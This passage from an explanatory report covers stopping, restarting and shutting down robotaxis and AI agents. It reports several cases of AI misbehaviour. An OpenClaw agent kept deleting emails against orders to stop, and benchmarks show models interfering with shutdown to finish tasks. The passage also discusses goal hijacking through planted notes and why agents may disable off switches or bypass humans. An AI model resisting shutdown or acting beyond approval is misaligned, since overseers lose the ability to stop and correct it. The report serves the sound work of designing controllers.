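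Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that some experts first suspected the cars had lost their mobile connection. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stoppage looked like a failure of operational management, not the cars' software. Waymo's later account supports this, because each car was following a cautious rule that had worked in smaller power cuts.

### Why a fallback can work for one car and fail for a fleet

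One car waiting a minute for advice barely affects traffic, but when hundreds of cars need advice at once, the wait depends on how many people can give it.

Let N be the number of cars in the area, m the number of requests that the assistants can answer each minute, and T the average number of minutes a car drives between requests. Each answer keeps one car moving for T minutes, so the assistants can keep at most m × T cars moving. If N is larger than that, the backlog grows until:

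stopped cars = N − m × T

Suppose that 800 cars are in the area and 20 assistants serve them, each taking one minute per request. These numbers are invented, but the ratio of one assistant to 40 cars is close to the one Waymo (2026) gave in February, when it had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars.

| | Ordinary evening | Blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Driving time between one car's requests (T) | 80 minutes | 20 minutes |
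| Requests per minute if all cars are moving | 10 | 40 |
| Requests the assistants can answer per minute (m) | 20 | 20 |
| Cars they can keep moving | All 800 | 400 |
| Time a car stands still per request | About 1 minute | About 20 minutes |

Each car requests help four times as often in the blackout, but it waits 20 times as long for an answer. The backlog would grow to about 250 waiting cars after 20 minutes and about 375 after 55 minutes, the time Waymo took to suspend rides after the surge began. A developer who tested the cars one at a time would see only the one-minute wait.

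The formula assumes that every answer gets a car moving. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith, the law professor who proposed a hierarchy of stopping places, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others. An assistant can't free a blocked car by telling it to cross. If a quarter of the answers went to such cars, the assistants would get only 15 cars a minute moving, and 500 of the 800 cars would be stopped instead of 400.

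To clear a jam like this, the company has to free certain cars first. Smith expects this to be difficult if the company's system treats every car as independent. He also doubts that a car counts as Level 4 if it waits for remote advice in a live lane where a human driver wouldn't stop.

Companies that run many AI agents have the same problem if each agent pauses to ask a person when a shared service fails. If 200 agents stop at once and two employees each handle one agent every five minutes, the last agent waits more than eight hours. Halfway through the database move, it was worth waiting up to 3.5 hours for an answer, but the employees would have dealt with only 84 of the agents by then.

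### What Waymo changed

In the example, 40 assistants would be just enough to keep all 800 cars moving. But the original 20 would be enough if each car requested advice at only a quarter as many dark traffic lights as it does now. It can therefore be easier to reduce requests than to hire enough people for a rare emergency.

Waymo changed its software so that it can now tell its cars when a region has lost power, and they don't need to contact remote assistance at dark traffic lights. The company's director of product management explained this at a city hearing in March (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo also added an alert that warns its staff when requests about dark lights suddenly increase.

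The change makes the cars somewhat less cautious. Waymo introduced the confirmation checks when it had fewer cars and less experience. The 7,000 crossings suggest that its cars can usually handle traffic lights that are out, but the company hasn't published how many of them involved a remote assistant.

The new software also addresses only one reason many cars might stop at once. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo's cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks show in San Francisco, and some needed towing. Many people nearby reported losing mobile service. In ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026), Koopman explains that a car can't get help without a connection, and that even with a connection, a few dozen assistants can't free 100 cars at once.

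San Francisco's mayor then asked the state for new standards that would require companies to show they are ready for large crowds and changing traffic patterns (KQED, *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle*, 2026). A firefighters' union president described a chain reaction in which one confused car stops and the robotaxis lined up behind it stop too.

A company can prepare for this by limiting how many cars are in an area at once. If its assistants could support only 400 cars during a blackout, it would need to send the other 400 elsewhere before the backlog formed. The cars would still need a fallback that works without a connection, such as moving to a parking space they had already identified.

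### How often stopping goes wrong

*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) surveys publicly documented incidents in which automated vehicles stopped in bad places or responded badly to people. Its table has 11 entries from 2022 to 2026. In one, a robotaxi in Austin stopped in the road and obstructed an ambulance on its way to a shooting in which three people died. In another, taken from a 2024 hearing, a vehicle blocked police responding to a mass shooting.

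Some of the robotaxis that blocked traffic had followed their fallback. During severe weather in Austin, several robotaxis pulled over but partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped in traffic lanes at the same time in San Francisco's North Beach neighbourhood and couldn't clear the road.

The survey collects cases and gives no rate. Tandon and colleagues didn't count the miles driven or the stops that prevented a crash. Five of the 11 entries come from a single hearing, one is about a food delivery robot, and a few describe vehicles that kept moving when they should have stopped. The survey is good evidence of the kinds of harm a stop can do, but it doesn't show whether vehicles stop too often.

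Companies hold some of the missing data. California defines a "stoppage event" as a stop of at least two minutes in which the vehicle can't proceed without outside help. Waymo reports data on these stops to the state every quarter but claims that the data is confidential. Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies how often remote assistants help their vehicles, and all seven refused to answer, according to its report *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

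### When vehicles should have stopped but drove on

If developers responded to these incidents by making vehicles less likely to stop, more vehicles might keep driving when they should stop. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a California freeway, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another car appeared to try to get past a traffic break, in which police weave across the lanes to slow traffic.

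California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. It had already imposed restrictions after cars drove into construction zones in May, so the earlier corrections had not solved the problem (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). Waymo then paused freeway driving across the United States (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). It also recalled its cars for a software update to improve how they handle closed freeway lanes and junctions where a person directs traffic (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*).

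Asking a person doesn't always prevent such mistakes. Markey's office cites a National Transportation Safety Board investigation, which found that a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. Waymo had told the senator that its driving system can reject an assistant's suggestions, but in this case it followed the incorrect advice.

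Waymo's overall crash record is much better than that of human drivers. Its figures cover about 271 million driverless miles in five areas up to June 2026. Over that distance, its cars had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse than average human drivers would have had. That is 55 fewer crashes, which implies about three instead of 58. They also had 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed. The comparison includes crashes that were other people's fault.

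Insurance claims show a similar pattern. In a study of 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the overall driving population (summarised in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026)). *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) explains that such comparisons need mileage data, so they cover only operators that publish it.

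These results are strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often, but they don't measure how well the cars choose between stopping and driving on. A robotaxi that delays an ambulance for 40 minutes may never appear in the crash figures. The figures also don't separate the benefit of cautious stopping from that of better driving, so nobody could use them to predict how many extra crashes would follow if a developer made the cars more reluctant to stop.

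### Restarting after a stop

Most of Waymo's long stops during the blackout ended with the car driving on, so a developer has to plan the restart as well as the stop. Kröger and Brettin (August 2026), in *Automated vehicles*, point out that most research on fallbacks doesn't cover what happens once the vehicle is stationary. They examine what should happen to privately owned cars after they stop.

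They list nearly 30 reasons for a minimal risk manoeuvre and sort them into three groups:

- Something goes wrong within the conditions the car was designed for, such as a power failure, a lost radio connection, a crash or local fog.
- The car reaches the limits of those conditions, for example because its sensors no longer provide reliable information.
- Something happens that the designers hadn't allowed for, such as unexpected behaviour by a passenger.

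The reason for the stop matters because some problems, such as fog, may clear while the car waits, but others, such as a broken sensor, won't. Someone also has to judge whether the problem is likely to return soon after the car sets off.

Kröger and Brettin describe three choices for a remote operator: leave the car where it is, return it to traffic, or "limp" it to a better place at reduced capability. If the car is in a motorway lane, the operator has a strong reason to move it. But the connection could drop during the move, a faulty car could swerve into a faster lane, and other drivers may not expect a stationary car to start moving.

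The hard shoulder is usually safer, so the operator has more time there. Even if the car works again, joining fast traffic from a standstill may be more dangerous than staying. Traffic is slower on city streets, so stopping and restarting are both less risky there.

Kröger and Brettin don't put numbers on these risks, but the imaginary robotaxi fleet from earlier can illustrate the choice. It had 0.02 expected collisions per hour in a live lane and 0.0005 per hour on the shoulder. Suppose limping to a better place adds 0.003 expected collisions, and a car that limps from the lane to the shoulder waits two hours there for collection. The risk after it leaves the motorway is small enough to ignore.

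| Where the car is | Help arrives after | Expected collisions if it stays | Expected collisions if it limps | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live lane | 30 minutes | 0.010 | 0.004 | Limp to the shoulder |
| Shoulder | 2 hours | 0.001 | 0.003 | Stay |
| Shoulder | 8 hours | 0.004 | 0.003 | Limp to the next exit |

The same car in the same place can therefore need a different response if the recovery truck is late. The operator should reconsider the choice when the expected waiting time changes.

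Rejoining traffic also carries the risk that the car will have to stop again. Suppose a car pulled onto the shoulder because of heavy rain that has since ended. Pulling out adds 0.0005 expected collisions. If the rain returns, the car might have to stop in a live lane for half an hour, which adds another 0.01. With a 20% chance of more rain, the total is 0.0005 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.0025. Waiting two hours for help is safer, since it adds only 0.001. The car should rejoin traffic only if the chance of more rain is below 5%.

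To find the questions an operator would need to answer, Kröger and Brettin drew "scenario trees" for five of the reasons. Each tree starts with a problem, such as a failed power supply, and branches at yes-or-no questions until it reaches an outcome. They developed the trees in two brainstorming sessions with up to eight knowledgeable participants.

In most of the cases the car could stop safely, but in some it would have kept driving in a way that broke traffic rules or went beyond its design. Many branches of the trees ended with the car returning to traffic temporarily, sometimes with a partly defective driving system. The trees don't include probabilities, so they can help an operator work through a situation but can't show which choice is safest.

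### What the rules leave out

The EU's 2022 approval rules let a fully automated vehicle leave its minimal risk condition only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause of the stop is gone. ISO's standard, by contrast, always requires a person to be involved. In Germany, the operator checks the manoeuvres that the stationary car proposes and can suggest another if the car requests one.

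According to Kröger and Brettin, these rules leave out most of the detail an operator needs. The rules don't explain how to move a car whose fault remains, or what to do with one that still drives but has lost its backup power supply. The EU leaves the procedure to the manufacturer's operating manual.

A rule about leaving a minimal risk condition may also apply too late. The Cruise robotaxi first stopped through emergency braking, then began moving again to reach a minimal risk condition. A check required only after it reached that condition would not have kept it still. Regulators would need to require a check before any movement after a collision.

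Kröger and Brettin suggest that a car perhaps shouldn't drive automatically in places where a stop would leave it in an unacceptable position that the operator couldn't improve. They add that fleets need separate study, since a shoulder that is safe for one car may not have room for several. During the blackout, Waymo had its cars park so that it could return them to their depots in waves. A company should likewise restart a large group of AI agents in stages, because a shared service that has just recovered could fail again if they all use it at once.

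Kröger and Brettin expect remote operators to make mistakes. After hours with little to do, an operator may suddenly face a difficult decision, perhaps while other vehicles need attention. The operator's main source of information is the stopped car's own sensors, which may be the reason it stopped. After the Cruise crash, a person looking at the right camera could have seen the pedestrian's legs. If that camera had failed, the operator would have needed someone at the scene to look under the car.

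## Shutdown when the agent itself cannot be trusted

An AI agent with the wrong goal may ignore an order to stop, so the controller needs a way to disable it without its cooperation. A stopped robotaxi, by contrast, normally stays where it is when a remote operator tells it to.

### Why a wrong goal defeats correction and replanning

Correction and replanning both rely on the agent to interpret guidance and carry out the plan, so neither is safe if the agent's goal is wrong. For example, the agent in the database move might read a note planted by an attacker and then treat sending every record to an outside address as its task.

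If the agent is pursuing an attacker's goal, a better plan makes it more likely to succeed, and each attempt at correction gives it more time to act.

The controller can't easily tell whether a correction has worked, either. Sentry, one of the correction systems tested on shopping and software tasks, counts a failure as resolved if the agent resumes useful work over the next ten steps. But an agent with a wrong goal can also do useful work, since copying the records accurately serves both the company and the attacker.

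A separate planner doesn't solve the problem if the same agent carries out the plan. The company can instead shut the agent down, delete the planted note and start a new agent from the original instructions. This works if the goal came from something the agent read. If it came from the model's training, a new agent built on the same model may have it too, so the company needs a different model or a person to finish the move.

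### An agent that carried on after orders to stop

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was testing an AI agent called OpenClaw on her email. It had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue then connected it to her main inbox and told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she approved (TechBriefly, 2026). She watched it "speedrun deleting" the inbox without her approval (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

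Yue repeatedly told the agent to stop, but it carried on until she shut it down from the Mac mini it was running on, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026). "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote. TechBriefly reports more than 200 deleted emails, while the AI Incident Database describes an attempt to delete emails. Both accounts are based on what Yue reported.

The likely cause is an ordinary limit on how much text a language model can take in at once. When a long session fills that space, the software compresses the record of the session so that it can continue, as Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* explains. Yue said that the agent lost her instruction to wait for approval when this happened. She had already tried to make the agent more cautious by deleting every instruction to "be proactive" that she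 could find.

The lost instruction explains why the agent began deleting, but not why newer messages telling it to stop had no effect. Those messages were only text for the agent to read. Ending the process worked because it didn't depend on the agent reading, understanding or agreeing with an order.

A controller should therefore run under an account that the agent can't change, on a different machine if possible. An agent with administrator access to the controller's machine could switch the controller off, even by accident while tidying up. People also need to be able to reach the outside stop quickly. Yue had one, but the agent kept working while she ran to another computer to use it.

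### What a shutdown has to cover

Ending the process was enough in the inbox case, but when an agent has been working across several systems, ending its process may stop only some of the activity it started.

| What may still be active | Why it can outlast the process | What the controller should do |
|---|---|---|
| The process itself | Many servers restart a failed program automatically | Turn off the restart, then end the process |
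| Credentials | A key works for any program that holds it | Revoke the agent's keys and any others it could have read |
| Scheduled jobs | A different program runs them at the set time | Cancel every job the agent created or changed |
| Copies and sub-agents | They run as separate processes, perhaps on other machines | Find and stop each one |
| Actions already sent | An outside system is carrying them out | Ask its operator to cancel them, or offset them afterwards |

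Suppose the agent in the database move has started three sub-agents to copy regional records, scheduled a job to delete the old tables at 2 a.m., and asked a mailing service to email 500 customers. If the controller ends only the main process, the sub-agents keep copying, the mailing service sends the emails, and the scheduled job deletes the old tables. An employee who saw the process end at 4 p.m. might go home believing the agent had stopped.

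The controller should usually revoke the credentials first, because that blocks every process that relies on them, including copies the company doesn't know about. This is easier if the company gives each agent its own key and makes the sub-agents' keys depend on it, so that revoking the agent's key also disables theirs. If employees and agents share a key, revoking it also locks out the people who have to clean up.

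Cutting the machine's network connection also keeps the agent from using keys missing from the company's list, like the token at PocketOS, though it doesn't stop sub-agents running elsewhere. The company should then watch its systems' logs for new activity under the agent's identity, especially when scheduled jobs would normally run.

A controlled stop would give an untrustworthy agent another minute to act. The controller should therefore cut off the agent's access at once, unless leaving the work half-finished would do more harm than the agent would do in that minute.

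*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which covers agents that learn from rewards, argues that the real difficulty with a kill switch is training an agent that doesn't learn to avoid it. If developers could do that, an external shutdown would meet less resistance from the agent. The paper also claims that installing the switch is no technical challenge, which underrates the work of stopping a software agent.

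### The off-switch game

An agent with a fixed goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, since it can't reach the goal once it is off. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out the philosopher Elliott Thornley's proof that, under six assumptions, an agent will reliably try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen when nobody presses it. One assumption is that the agent cares only about results, not about whether it has tampered with the button. The proof wouldn't apply to an agent that developers had successfully trained to care about leaving the button alone.

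*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead gives a robot the goal of doing what is best for a person, but the robot isn't sure what that is. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

Suppose the database agent is considering deleting 500 records that look like duplicates. Deleting them saves 10 hours of work if they are duplicates and wastes 10 hours if they aren't. The table gives the expected hours saved when the agent is 60% sure and when it is 99% sure that they are duplicates.

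| Choice | 60% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Delete without asking | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 | 9.8 |
| Wait for a person who never errs | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 9.9 |
| Wait for a person who errs 20% of the time | 4 | 7.9 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

At 60%, waiting for a perfect judge is worth four hours more than deleting at once, because the person knows whether the deletion would be a mistake and blocks it if so. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If the person always chooses what is best for them, the agent never does worse by leaving the switch alone, and it does strictly better whenever it believes the action could turn out either well or badly.

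The advantage shrinks as the agent becomes more certain. At 99%, waiting for a perfect judge gains only 0.1 hours, and waiting for a person who errs 20% of the time loses 1.9. The agent then has a reason to bypass the person. Let p be the agent's confidence that the action is right, and e the chance that the person makes the wrong choice. If the possible gain and loss are the same size and p is above 50%, waiting is better only when:

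e < 1 − p

An agent should defer to a person only if the person is wrong less often than the agent expects to be. If it is 60% sure it is right, it should defer to someone who is wrong up to 40% of the time, but if it is 99% sure, it should defer only to someone who is wrong at most 1% of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an automated car driving a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler is a poor judge, so nobody would want the toddler to be able to switch it off. But a faulty agent could be just as certain that it knew what people wanted, and it would then wrongly treat the adults around it as poor judges too.

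An agent that is too uncertain keeps deferring and gets little done, so *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the required level of uncertainty as a fine balance. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the loss from uncertainty was larger when the agent had more actions to choose from, as language-model agents normally do. Thorstad argues more broadly that technical solutions to the shutdown problem reduce model performance.

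The model also covers a single decision in which the person is the agent's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with other sources might do better by disabling its off switch, learning more and then deciding for itself.

The off-switch game assumes that the agent wants what is best for the person, and this is the assumption that matters most for a controller. An agent working for an attacker doesn't want that, so it learns nothing from the company's order to stop about whether it is reaching its goal. The game gives developers a reason to train agents to be unsure of their objectives, but it offers no protection once an agent has the wrong objective.

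### Learning agents that don't avoid interruption

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, studied how interruptions affect what an agent learns. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and comes to prefer those that earn more reward. If people often interrupt it during a rewarding activity, it may learn to avoid the interruptions, for example by disabling the button that triggers them. It could also learn to seek interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong wanted the agent to learn the behaviour it would learn if nobody ever interrupted it.

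Whether it does so depends on how the agent calculates an action's value. Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 points for using the street, but half the time an operator sends it home from there, and it then earns nothing. The indoor route always earns 6 points.

The Sarsa method learns from the action the robot actually takes next. Half the time that action is going home, so Sarsa estimates that the street is worth 5 points, and the robot learns to stay indoors. Q-learning uses the best action available at each step, even if the robot doesn't take it. It estimates that the street is worth 10 points, so the robot keeps choosing it despite the interruptions.

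Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already safely interruptible and that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. The changed version learns from the action the agent would have chosen without the interruption. They extended the result to ideal agents, which no real computer could run, in environments that follow fixed, computable rules. The proofs hold only if people limit how often they interrupt, because an agent that people constantly stop never gets enough experience to learn the task.

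These results don't carry over automatically to language-model agents. Developers commonly train such agents on the actions they actually take, which is closer to Sarsa than to Q-learning. A language model can also work out from its instructions that stopping would leave a task unfinished, even if nobody has ever interrupted the model before. Researchers therefore have to test whether these models stop when told to.

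### Whether current models stop when told

In the largest of the early studies, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) gave thirteen models a series of simple maths problems and announced a shutdown partway through. Across more than 100,000 trials, several models interfered with the shutdown to finish the task. Some did so up to 97% of the time when explicitly told not to.

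Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance to shutdown. Thorstad reports that three of the most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, initially resisted in 88% to 95% of trials. An instruction from the user to allow the shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else, Grok 4's rate fell to 2%. A team at Google DeepMind then wrote still clearer instructions and eliminated resistance in the three models it tested, even when it told them that a newer model would replace them.

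Researchers disagree about what this shows. Thorstad points out that it was one task with no serious harm at stake, that a single model accounted for most of the remaining problem, and that the other results could count as evidence against widespread resistance. On this reading, the models were unsure which of two instructions took priority. Fortune (2026) reports a similar finding from Google DeepMind: scheming almost disappeared once the prompts stopped stressing the goal's importance. But Dawn Song, whose team studied models that protect other models from shutdown, told Fortune that her team's prompts contained no such language.

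*SurvAIval* (2026) measured 15 models and counted any attempt to prevent, delay or reverse a shutdown, whatever the motive. It describes clearer instructions as at most a partial remedy. Developers need to know the motive to decide what to fix, but a controller has the same problem regardless, because it usually has to stop an agent in the middle of a task.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful recent figures. It inserted requests to stop into records of agents at work and recorded how models responded. It tested seven models on two sets of software tasks and one set of real conversations with developers, using six different requests at ten points in each record. Each model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its operator.

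Across all seven models, 0.8% to 3.6% of responses failed to comply, depending on the set. The table shows the results for Terminal-Bench 2, which had the highest rate. The last column covers a separate test in which the researchers hid a false stop request in data the agent was reading, and the right response was to carry on.

| Model | Didn't comply, with signature check | Didn't comply, without it | Stopped for a false request |
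|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

When a model has no signature to check, an attacker can easily interrupt it if it obeys every stop request, but it may ignore its own operator if it is suspicious. Some refusals in these tests were therefore reasonable caution. On Terminal-Bench, the most common reason models gave for carrying on was that the request looked suspicious (38.6%), but few of those models had used the signature check.

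In the developer conversations, 60.8% of the responses that failed to comply came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models put the task first or argued that it was nearly finished, and one took a warning about its budget as a reason to hurry. In the tests without signatures, the model kept working with no sign of refusing in 77% of the responses that failed to comply, so a controller that waited for an explicit refusal would have missed them.

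Even at a rate of 0.3%, about three in every 1,000 agents would carry on after an order to stop. The rate also depends heavily on the test. Faisal (2026) reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro resisted shutdown in 40% of the relevant cases when the Beijing firm Concordia AI ran scripted tests without added safeguards.

Biyani and colleagues gave the models ordinary goals, and they warn that a model that acquired a harmful goal in training might resist more. They also didn't test whether an agent would try to prevent people from requesting a shutdown. They counted a reply agreeing to stop as compliance, though such a reply doesn't show that any process has permanently ended. The low resistance rates are encouraging for routine interruptions, but the tests didn't cover the agents that most need stopping.

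### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act will require a stop procedure for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI used for hiring, credit decisions and the safety of essential services such as water supply. An agent that moves a company's customer records would probably not be classed as high-risk.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually its developer, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Where appropriate and proportionate, these overseers must be able to detect anomalies, override the system's output, and interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". The provider can build these measures into the system or specify them for the organisation that uses it.

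None of this applies yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The Annex III rules were due to apply in August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them so that the necessary technical standards would be ready, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026).

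Many existing systems will have longer to comply or may never have to. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an Annex III system already on the market before December 2027 is covered only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not they are modified. The same amendments reduced the Act's obligations for machinery, so the stop requirements for an industrial robot may come mainly from the EU's machinery rules.

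Article 14 doesn't define a safe state or mention credentials, scheduled jobs or sub-agents. Still, it would be hard to argue that people can oversee an agent effectively if the provider's stop button only sends it a message that it can ignore. Halting an agent that helps run a city's water supply also wouldn't be enough if it stopped while a valve was in the wrong position.

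## A rule for choosing the response

When an agent is flagged, the controller has to act without knowing whether the flag is a false alarm, the agent has made a local mistake, its plan no longer works or it has the wrong goal. Developers can give the controller a fixed sequence of responses, starting with a mild one and moving to a stronger one each time the last one fails. They can instead train a model on the results of past runs to pick a response, or have the controller estimate the probability of each cause and choose the response with the lowest expected loss.

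### Ladders and other fixed rules

Anthropic's controller for its coding agent is a ladder, which tries mild responses first and asks the user only after repeated refusals. A ladder doesn't require probability estimates, and people can check it before the agent starts. Each failed response also helps identify the problem, since a plan is more likely to be broken if redoing a step doesn't help. But an agent with a wrong goal stays active while the controller tries the mild responses.

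A fixed rule can also go straight to a strong response. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for writing such rules. Each rule names a triggering event, a condition to check and a response, which can be to stop the agent, ask the user, carry out a prepared action or have the agent's model reconsider its plan. One rule checks every "pour" command before a household robot carries it out, and stops the robot unless the target is on a list of things that can safely get wet, such as a houseplant.

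With these rules in place, the robot completed none of the hazardous tasks in ten categories, compared with up to 79% in a category without them. The share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%, so it lost about one in 13 of those it would otherwise have finished.

In a test of such rules, a coding agent received 750 risky instructions and tried to run 422 programs, of which the rules flagged 333. The researchers read the flagged programs and let 58 (17%) run because they could do no harm. These false alarms all fell in four of the 25 risk categories, where they made up every flag. Since every instruction in the test was meant to be risky, the share of false alarms would probably be higher in ordinary work.

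Writing the rules takes effort, so the researchers also had OpenAI's o1 model write them. About 96% of what o1's rules for robots stopped was hazardous, but the rules stopped only 71% of the hazards.

The outside layer that Qin and colleagues built for robots has five responses, ranging from continuing to handing over to a person. It chooses among them based on the type of failure, the risk, the robot's surroundings and whether the action is reversible. After a failed grasp, the layer may let a simulated robot try again. If a real robot is holding something fragile, the layer may pause it and ask a person to confirm the next move. Every skill comes with a description of its risk and how to undo it. For example, the robot undoes a grasp by letting go and pulling back.

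In simulation, robots with this layer recovered from 90.7% of failures, compared with 33.4% for robots with no layer and 58.0% for robots whose skills each had their own safety checks. Rollback succeeded in only 53.3% of cases, partly because some skills have no way to undo their effects.

During runs, the layer responded correctly to every violation it detected, but it detected only 61.3% of all violations. It detected a person standing too close in 24.8% of cases, mainly because that check was active only in the shared-workspace setting. Raising the detectors' sensitivity from 0.5 to its maximum of 1 increased detection from 39.6% to 96.4% and ended unsafe continuation. Qin and colleagues expect higher sensitivity to cause more false alarms, but their results don't show how many.

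### A selector trained on paired runs

*MAS-Gate* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model, the Editor, to intervene in a system of agents that pass their results along. Each time an agent finishes, the Editor can leave the output alone, have the agent try again, attach a warning, rerun an earlier agent, guide the next one or insert a new subtask. It can intervene only once in a run.

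To train the Editor, the researchers completed each run both with and without the intervention, starting from the same point. They then calculated a reward:

reward = change in task score + 0.1 × change in the agents' average contribution − cost of the intervention

An agent's contribution depends on how much its output helps a language model predict the right answer and how much later agents use that output. The penalty is 0.03 for a warning or guidance, 0.08 for a retry, 0.10 for a new subtask and 0.12 for rerunning an earlier agent. Leaving the output alone scores zero.

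If an answer is either right or wrong, and the small contribution term is ignored, a retry is worthwhile only when its chance of rescuing the run exceeds its chance of spoiling it by more than eight percentage points. The Editor can therefore learn the balance between rescuing and spoiling for each situation, whereas Vasudev and colleagues measured it for an agent as a whole.

In one run, the agents had to find out who helped a not-for-profit monorail company finance its bonds. The first agent identified the company but not who had helped it. When the Editor left this output alone, the system wrongly named a federal agency. The first agent found the correct answer, the State of Nevada, when the Editor ordered a retry.

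Across six sets of tasks, the system averaged 47.9 out of 100 with the Editor and 44.2 with the best competing method. Two general-purpose models, which chose from the same interventions without special training, averaged 33.5 and 34.1. This suggests that models have to learn when to intervene. The comparison doesn't include the same system without interventions, so it doesn't show how much the Editor adds.

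The Editor can't pause an agent or shut it down, so it has no safe response to a wrong goal. Adding those responses would be difficult because the Editor's training needs a known right answer and two runs from the same starting point. Lin and colleagues left out a set of simulated customer-service tasks because long exchanges with many tool calls made paired runs impractical. Live agents often have similar exchanges. A company also can't let an agent leak customer records to learn how much a shutdown would have helped.

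### Choosing by lowest expected loss

An expected-loss rule multiplies the loss from a response under each possible cause by the probability of that cause, then adds the results. None of these three teams tested such a rule, so an example can show how it works but not how well it would perform.

The table gives invented losses for the database move, in minutes of staff time, assuming the controller sticks with its first choice. The pause cuts off the agent's access from outside while a person investigates.

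| Response | False alarm | Local mistake | Broken plan | Wrong goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | 20 | 40 | 500 |
| Correct | 1 | 2 | 30 | 400 |
| Replan | 6 | 6 | 8 | 350 |
| Enforced pause | 10 | 10 | 12 | 30 |
| Shut down | 40 | 40 | 45 | 40 |

The loss from continuing after a local mistake is only 20 because agents often recover unaided, as Duan and colleagues found.

The best response depends on the information the controller has. The next table lists, in order, the probabilities of a false alarm, a local mistake, a broken plan and a wrong goal, then the expected loss from each response.

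| What the controller knows | Probabilities (%) | Continue | Correct | Replan | Pause | Shut down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that there is a flag | 54.5, 35, 10, 0.5 | 13.5 | 6.2 | 7.9 | 10.3 | 40.5 |
| The new database is rejecting records | 10, 20, 69.5, 0.5 | 34.3 | 23.4 | 9.1 | 11.5 | 43.5 |
| The agent has read a note containing instructions | 50, 35, 10, 5 | 36.0 | 24.2 | 23.4 | 11.2 | 40.5 |
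| The agent has tried to email records to an unfamiliar address and can ignore the pause | 30, 30, 10, 30 | 160.0 | 123.9 | 109.4 | 127.2 | 40.5 |

If the controller has no information beyond the flag, correction has the lowest expected loss of the five responses, at 0.545 × 1 + 0.35 × 2 + 0.10 × 30 + 0.005 × 400 = 6.2 minutes. Replanning is best if the database is rejecting records, and the pause is best if the agent has read a suspicious note.

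Shutdown is best only when the agent can ignore a pause, because the loss from pausing an agent with a wrong goal then rises from 30 to 400. A pause that holds is better than shutdown whatever caused the divergence, and its expected loss would be 16.2 even after the attempted email. After that attempt, the controller should choose shutdown if an agent with a wrong goal has more than a 22% chance of getting around the pause.

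A company with a safe fallback can add it to the table. Suppose locking both databases loses 15 minutes under the first three causes and 120 under a wrong goal, because the agent could still read customer records. After the suspicious note, the expected loss is 20.3 minutes. Only a pause has a lower expected loss, so the fallback is the best choice when nobody is available to investigate.

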